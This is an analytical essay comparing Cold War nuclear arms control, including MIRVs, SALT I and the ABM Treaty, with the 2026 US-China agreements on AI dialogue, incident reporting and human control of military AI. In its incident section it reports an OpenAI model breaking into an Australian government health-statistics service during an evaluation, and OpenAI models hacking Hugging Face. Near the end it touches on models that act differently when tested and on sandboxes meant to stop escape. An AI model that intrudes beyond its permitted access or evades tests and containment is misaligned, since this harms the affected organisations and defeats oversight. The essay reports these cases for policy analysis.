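For most of the Cold War the United States tried to keep better weapons than the Soviet Union, and from 1963 it also signed agreements with Moscow to make nuclear war less likely. Some of those agreements lasted decades. But in 1972 Washington deliberately left missiles with multiple warheads, one of its best new weapons, out of a treaty, and within two years the Soviet Union was deploying them too.

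### Making up for Soviet numbers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies had far larger armies in Europe than NATO, the American-led alliance. Matching them would have been very expensive, so President Eisenhower relied on America's much larger nuclear arsenal. Defence planners later called this an offset strategy, meaning using better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers.

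Washington also tried to protect its nuclear lead by treaty. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have let the United States keep its bombs in return for a promise to disarm eventually, while forbidding anyone else to build them. Moscow refused both that plan and a missile freeze that President Johnson proposed in 1964, when the United States was well ahead. Soviet leaders began serious talks about missile numbers only at the end of the 1960s, when they had almost caught up.

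By then the first offset was becoming less credible, because a president who used nuclear weapons to defend West Germany could expect to lose American cities. The second offset, which began in the 1970s, combined precision weapons, stealth aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and sensors to find targets for them. William Perry, who directed Pentagon research in the late 1970s, describes these three parts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike*. Small Wars Journal explains that airborne radar would spot Soviet reinforcements gathering far behind the front, and guided missiles would destroy them before they reached it. NATO could then rely less on the threat of nuclear war.

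The second offset took about 20 years to produce results. The United States never used the resulting weapons against the Soviet army, but it used them against Iraq in 1991 with great success. Soviet theorists understood the idea and had their own name for it, the "reconnaissance-strike complex", but Soviet industry couldn't build an equivalent. The American lead probably lasted because it depended on a whole electronics industry, whereas a lead based on a single device was much easier to close.

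### Why multiple warheads favoured the attacker

The MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, lets one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Johnson authorised the programme in 1965, and the first flight test took place in August 1968. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based long-range missiles, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads on them without new silos. They could also overwhelm the anti-missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

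But MIRVs made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. The table shows what happens when one side attacks all the other's silos.

| | One warhead per missile | Four warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| **Missiles the attacker fires** | 1,000 | 500 |
| **Warheads aimed at each silo** | 1 | 2 |
| **Missiles the victim has left** | 200 | 40 |
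| **Missiles the attacker has left** | 0 | 500 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up its whole force and ends up worse off than its victim. If each carries four, the attacker destroys 96 percent of the victim's missiles and keeps half its own. In a crisis, each side therefore has reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Submarines reduced this danger because they were hard to find and could retaliate even if every silo was destroyed, but both governments still worried a great deal about their silos.

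### Keeping MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, while a ban on MIRVs was still practical. Satellites and radar could detect a flight test, but nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. A ban therefore had to come before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted both countries to "stop where we are". He warned that if the talks left some weapons unrestricted, the arms race would shift to those weapons, a warning that gave *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) its title.

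President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep MIRVs. Because Congress was pressing for a ban, the two men offered one in April 1970 that they expected Moscow to reject. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but not production. It also required inspectors at missile sites, although Nixon's outside advisers thought a ban could be monitored without them. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal suited the side that made it, since the Americans had almost finished their tests and the Soviets hadn't started.

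The case for keeping MIRVs was stronger than it looks in hindsight. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress, weary of the Vietnam War, was unwilling to pay for a matching build-up. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called MIRVs the only feasible response, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). It is also uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted an honest offer.

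The agreement of May 1972, known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 and the United States 1,710, which preserved the Soviet lead in launchers but did nothing to protect the American lead in warheads. The White House reassured conservatives that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. But the government's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the same month, anticipated the criticism that the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV" while the United States could not catch up in launchers.

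### Five years ahead

The Soviet Union began flight-testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the first American test, and began deploying them in 1974. In 1969 the American arms control agency had expected the largest Soviet missiles to carry eight warheads each by 1978. Those missiles were bigger than American ones, so MIRVs let the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile. It was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

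Kissinger was alarmed even before the Soviet tests began. In March 1973 he told a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing them on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately admitted that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it. At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two sides agreed in principle that each could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, a ceiling high enough to permit most of what they already planned. According to testimony by Perry quoted in *The SALT Process*, each side added about 3,000 warheads between 1972 and the end of the decade.

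In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon, an arms control expert, quotes this remark in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) but doubts that thoughtlessness was the problem. In July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo explaining that American missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviets had MIRVs too. He took that risk partly because he doubted that Soviet warheads would be accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future.

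Kissinger told the Senate in 1979 that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. If he was right, the two governments were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each wanted to be the only one with MIRVs, but both would rather that neither had them than that both did. For a few years the Americans could have offered to give up a lead they were going to lose anyway, but by 1973 they had little left to trade.

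### Why the hotline and the ABM Treaty lasted

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teleprinter. President Johnson used this hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American navy ship, the *Liberty*. He told the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to investigate the attack, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

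The hotline was easy to accept because it limited nobody's weapons and cost very little. Whichever side was ahead, each government gained if the other could ask a question before it guessed wrong. Washington and Beijing had similar reasons to want the AI incident channel announced in 2026.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was much harder to negotiate, because it restricted a technology in which the United States expected to lead. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it together with SALT I. It let each country defend only two sites against missiles, later one, so that neither could attack and then block the retaliation. Anti-missile systems needed large radars and fixed launch sites, which made a big violation hard to hide.

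Each side also had selfish reasons to sign. Soviet leaders feared an expensive race against better American electronics. The US Senate had approved the first stage of a defensive system in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird concluded that Congress would pay for very few sites, so he wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When he thought Congress might pay for more, he pushed for a treaty that gave the United States four sites for every Soviet one. The Soviets insisted on equality, and Nixon accepted that they would sign nothing else.

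American officials who disagreed about the treaty's purpose could still support it. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Smith and his allies wanted a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird's side wanted time to improve American defences until Congress would fund them. Laird's side got the right to continue research and some testing, and a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The treaty lasted 30 years, outliving the Soviet Union, until President George W. Bush used that clause to withdraw in 2002 so that he could build limited missile defences.

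The treaty did not stop the spread of MIRVs, although Soviet missile defence had been one of the main arguments for them. By 1972 American planners also wanted MIRVs to hit Soviet missiles and to make up for the Soviet lead in launchers.

### Arms control as a way to compete

Maurer sees much of this history as a deliberate American strategy of using limits on numbers to move the competition towards quality, where the United States was stronger. Once a treaty limited Soviet missiles, Moscow couldn't answer each American improvement by building more of them. The United States could therefore stay ahead for less money than in an unlimited race. Laird told Nixon that under SALT I the country could make its missiles more accurate "at a very small price".

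Later treaties fit this account better. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles of certain ranges but did not cover those on ships and aircraft, where the United States had the advantage. START I, signed in 1991, required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heaviest missiles, a class the United States did not have. Both treaties sounded even-handed, which made them easier for the Soviets to accept.

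The strategy also reassured American allies. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that a technological edge made the American promise to defend West Germany more believable, which gave the Germans less reason to build their own bomb. A German bomb would have alarmed Moscow as well as Washington, so the edge may have helped the Soviet Union in this respect, even if the edge's military value was doubtful.

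David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, disputes the claim about cost. In *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021), he writes that arms control agreements did not reduce military spending, and that presidents often won the Senate's support by promising to fund new weapons in full. This makes the saving hard to demonstrate, though Maurer may still be right, since an unlimited race might have cost more.

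In *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Charles Glaser questions whether the edge was worth having. He is responding to a book by Brendan Green, who also argues that Washington capped numbers in order to compete on quality. Glaser argues that an advantage is of little use in a crisis if the other side can still destroy your cities. He also finds that American officials rarely considered how Moscow might respond during the years it would take to deploy a new weapon. But he concedes that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than most outside experts realised, so Soviet leaders may have had some reason to doubt that they could retaliate in future.

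Hindsight may also make the strategy look more coherent than it was. SALT I was largely the best deal Nixon could get from a reluctant Congress, and the Soviets cancelled out its main benefit within a few years. START I came in the last months of the Soviet Union, when Moscow was in no position to compete.

Maurer has since drawn up rules for competitive arms control. The first, according to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, is to avoid limiting technologies in which the United States has a decisive advantage. Nixon did this with MIRVs. The rule works only if the rival can't soon match the technology, or if the leader would still be content once the rival caught up.

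### From missiles to AI models

Maurer suggests applying the same approach to AI, and some of the history carries over. Beijing, like Moscow, is unlikely to sign an agreement that formally makes it second, but it might accept equal limits that leave the United States with an edge. American officials could also ask whether the United States would still want a new AI capability to exist once China had it too. The answer is probably no for a system that can break into power grids by itself.

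Counting is much harder with AI. Satellites can find large data centres, as they could find missile silos, but they can't show how capable a model is. They couldn't show how many warheads a MIRVed missile in its silo carried either, but missiles had flight tests to watch for, and models don't. A limit on chips would also leave developers free to improve their methods. If better methods doubled what each chip could do every year, a five-year freeze on chips, the same length as SALT I's freeze on launchers, would still allow a 32-fold increase in what those chips could do.

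The American lead in AI is also far shorter than its lead in MIRVs was. The Soviet Union had to design and build its own MIRVs, and needed five years to begin testing them. A Chinese company can distil an American model, and anyone can copy an open-weight one. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. Chinese developers are now about three months behind, so during talks of that length they could match the American model that was best at the start and then nine more rounds of progress.

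Scott adds in *Beyond the Space Race* that AI development is continuous and has no clear finish line, so governments may never agree on when a ban is still possible. Nixon had about a year and a half to seek a ban on MIRVs, from taking office in January 1969 to the end of American testing in the summer of 1970. He could also have stopped the programme himself, because the government was the only customer. A president who wanted to stop an AI capability would have to restrain several companies that sell their models to millions of people and rely on the income.

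Private control of AI complicates even a hotline. In 1967 Johnson could find out from his own navy where its aircraft were going and why. If China asked an American president why an AI agent was attacking its networks, the president might have to ask the company that made it, which might not know.

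## The Trump-Xi agreements on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. According to Bessent, they also agreed that people must take part in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become, which made them much easier to reach than a treaty like SALT I. But the two governments have left out most of the details that would let either hold the other to its word.

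### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as specialised risk management. Beijing seemed to see it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, which is how it had used climate talks. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

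In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The commitment was easy to make, because there was no sign that either planned to let a machine launch its missiles. It also did not cover AI in the systems that alert a president to an attack. A president who has a few minutes to decide and only an AI's analysis to rely on controls the decision mainly in a formal sense. Xiao Junyong (2026), in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, warned that AI was moving rapidly into nuclear decision-making.

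### Beijing, May 2026

During the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The summit ended without a signed agreement on AI. Four days later, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This was a weaker commitment than the protocol Bessent had described.

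In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. By contrast, Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

In July Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold their first AI talks under Trump in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Bessent had made the reverse argument in May, saying that China wanted talks because the United States was ahead. The Chinese commentators also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls, which it did in November.

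### Washington, September 2026

A few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) adds that it took place within the two countries' trade consultations, so the officials who negotiate tariffs were now also discussing AI safety.

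Trump gave little hint of this in public. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). But *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026) quotes China's account of the talks later that day, in which Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published no account of its own by the next morning, so these remarks are known only from China's account. In the same account, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". He was probably thinking of the chip controls, since Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests.

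Both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts on AI, which are nearly identical and three sentences each.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
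| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch makes no practical difference while Washington uses its new term for AI in general. It could matter if American officials later used "super intelligence" only for the most powerful systems, because they might then report fewer incidents than Beijing expected.

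The Chinese description of the dialogue's status was probably more accurate. In November, Bessent was still saying that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, according to a paraphrase in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). Neither text sets a date for opening the channel or mentions military AI or the testing of models.

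Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, which also covers tariffs and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. It says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel if an AI system causes an accident at sea or in the air, because naval and air force officers would need to talk to each other directly.

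### What happened to the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject. A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

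There seems to be no public report that the dialogue met separately in November, and neither government has announced any result from it. Officials may have met in private, or they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange.

Trump said after that conversation that both countries wanted some joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him telling NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. Xi didn't say what human control would require Chinese developers to do, so the contrast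 is smaller than it looks.

### What counts as an incident

Bessent has said the channel will let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. Nobody has said publicly who will staff it, how serious an incident must be, or what a government should do when it receives an alert.

A recent case shows how hard it would be to define an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the breach affected Australia, Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. But a model that breaks into one government's service could break into another's, and China would want to know about it.

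That summer OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models from many countries. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the United Nations Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had stopped his staff from using them against the attack, so they used an open Chinese model instead. The attack by American models threatened a website that Chinese developers also use, so it would seem to qualify for a report, but only if "serious" covers damage to a private company.

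A government can only report incidents it knows about, and the developer will usually know first. OpenAI can examine what its models did because they run on computers it controls. Moonshot can't see what a stranger does with a downloaded copy of Kimi, so Beijing would probably hear about an attack from the victim, if it heard at all. If each country had to report incidents involving its own models, the US would therefore file more reports than China even if both governments were honest, and American officials might come to resent that.

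An alert can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese power grid, and Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Washington sent it. Suppose Washington would send an alert after 80 percent of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. In 100 such cases, Beijing would receive 62 alerts, 56 about real accidents and 6 to cover up attacks.

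| | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
|---|---|
| **Beijing has no channel** | 30% |
| **An alert arrives** | 10% |
| **The channel exists but no alert arrives** | 63% |

Reporting an accident through the channel makes it much less alarming to the other side, but an accident that goes unreported is more alarming than it would be if the channel had never existed. If American officials decide that an accident is too minor to report, Beijing may take their silence as a sign of guilt. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for giving notice, and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Agreeing on which accidents to report may therefore matter more than having a faster connection.

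Beijing could check an alert by examining its own networks, but it could not know about incidents that Washington kept to itself. Each government has reason to stay silent, since a report reveals what its models can do and how poorly a company controlled them. Both would be most willing to report incidents the other was about to discover anyway. Those are also the incidents most likely to cause a dangerous misunderstanding, so the channel could be useful even if neither side reports much.

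Someone must also be willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent described the understanding about military AI on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways that would have very different effects: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

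A rule requiring human approval for every military decision would weaken defences that have to act within seconds. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 34 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a ship that had to wait that long for an officer's approval might fire too late. For this reason, navies already have defences that can fire automatically. Requiring approval only for launching major operations would sacrifice almost nothing militarily, because governments plan such operations for days or weeks and show no sign of wanting software to start a war.

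"Involved" is equally open to interpretation. If an AI system proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer has 36 seconds for each. A human is involved in every strike even though the system has made most of the decisions.

Neither government could easily check whether the other was complying. The same drone may be able to attack with or without a person's approval, depending on a software setting that a technician could change in minutes. Satellites can count drones but can't see the setting. The narrow version of the rule might hold anyway, because rulers want to decide when to go to war. The Party guards its power closely, so it has particular reason not to let a machine make that decision. The broad version would tempt both sides to cheat, since each would fear losing a battle to a rival that had stopped waiting for human approval.

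Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the Shenzhen talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how it would work. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments endorsed it. Bessent's account is believable because it fits Xi's public statements about human control, but Bessent was also promoting the results of Trump's trip. Chinese officers also can't follow a rule they know only from an American television interview.

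### Does the understanding have "nothing to do with competition"?

Bessent said an agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition." Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips, including chips they rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day. If Bessent's account is correct, the presidents still reached their understanding two days after that threat. This is some evidence that the two countries can agree on a shared danger during a dispute over who will lead. But the understanding required almost nothing of either side, so it is weak evidence that a more demanding one would have survived the same week.

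The understanding is separate from the competition mainly because it is so narrow. A stricter rule that required human approval for individual strikes would take away part of the military advantage that Washington hopes to get from its AI lead. The side with faster and better AI, which for now is probably the United States, loses more by waiting for approval.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could say the same about American models. If each country thinks it can be safe only by leading, their safety policies are zero-sum even when they agree on a guardrail.

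The structure of the talks also ties AI to trade, since Bessent leads for the United States on both. The two countries' trade truce runs out in January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could end too. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, although both countries had an interest in those talks. On the other hand, negotiators who handle both subjects can offer concessions on one in return for concessions on the other. Washington could, for instance, license more chips for Chinese companies that accepted outside safety tests.

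Some governments also suspect that safety is a pretext for withholding technology. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation in Shanghai, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a thinly veiled attack on American chip controls. Each new control announced just before a summit makes that suspicion more plausible.

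### First step or empty promise?

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, rejects the idea that the US-China relationship is zero-sum. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as saying at a dinner that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation". Bessent said at the same dinner that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Most outside experts expect something between these two views.

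At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also on the panel, thought that even a limited official dialogue mattered because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to take part. Both wanted the November exchange to produce a regular dialogue and a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Chan considered both feasible, but there was no public sign of either by early December.

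James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that when asked whether arms control was a suitable model, he replied, "The short answer is no." He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

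Chinese experts who favour talks also tend to have modest aims. Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another analyst, Teng, told China Daily that Washington and Moscow had cooperated on nuclear risks while competing fiercely, and that "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection." China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which likes to present itself as the more responsible power, so the experts it quotes may make Chinese opinion look more favourable to talks than it is. But the commentators who expected only more American controls also appeared in state media, so Beijing evidently allows both views.

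CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough in September but says analysts valued the new working groups, which might keep disputes from escalating. That is a fair defence of the September agreement if the groups meet. The sceptics have the better case on Shenzhen, because the two presidents endorsed guardrails there without discussing specific ones.

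### What could come next

Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side discusses a few incidents, perhaps using only information that is already public. Officials could review the Australian case together, for example, and discuss whether each side would have sent an alert. They would learn before a real emergency where their thresholds differ, without revealing any secrets.

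They could also share methods for testing and containing models. Sheehan's examples are measuring the risk of losing control, testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and building "sandboxes", closed environments that a model can't escape. China may be interested. Its ministries defended their draft export controls partly as a response to the risk of AI escaping control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

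In Armstrong and colleagues' model, at an enmity of 1, a three-month lead gives only a 13 percent chance of safety if complete safety takes 24 extra months. Shared methods that cut the extra time to 12 months would raise that chance to 25 percent. Doubling the lead would raise it as much, but would give Beijing a new reason for fear.

Some AI safety methods are less risky to share than others. A developer that knows the exact questions in a safety test can train its model to pass it, and a good test of hacking ability can help a rival build a model that is better at hacking. The two governments could begin by sharing ways to contain a model, which help the other side prevent accidents but do little to make its models more capable.

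Under a more demanding agreement, each government would notify the other when one of its companies had built a model with dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The notice could give the type of danger and the date without explaining how the model worked. Because American models reach most such abilities first, Washington would send most of the notices and Beijing would gain time to repair its systems. The United States would lose little if it wants its lead only for self-defence, but a good deal if it also wants to use new hacking tools against China. Beijing would also learn how far ahead American companies were, including with unreleased models.

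Amodei proposed a longer sequence of steps to the Security Council in September. Countries would start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman also called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the strict testing rules both men favour, so both have a commercial reason to support those rules. The biological weapons ban has little to do with that interest, and neither government would have to give up anything it admits to wanting.

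Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when tariffs and the expiring truce will probably take up most of their time. They could still name the officials who will answer the incident channel and agree on a few examples of what those officials must report. Neither country would have to give up any of its lead to do this.
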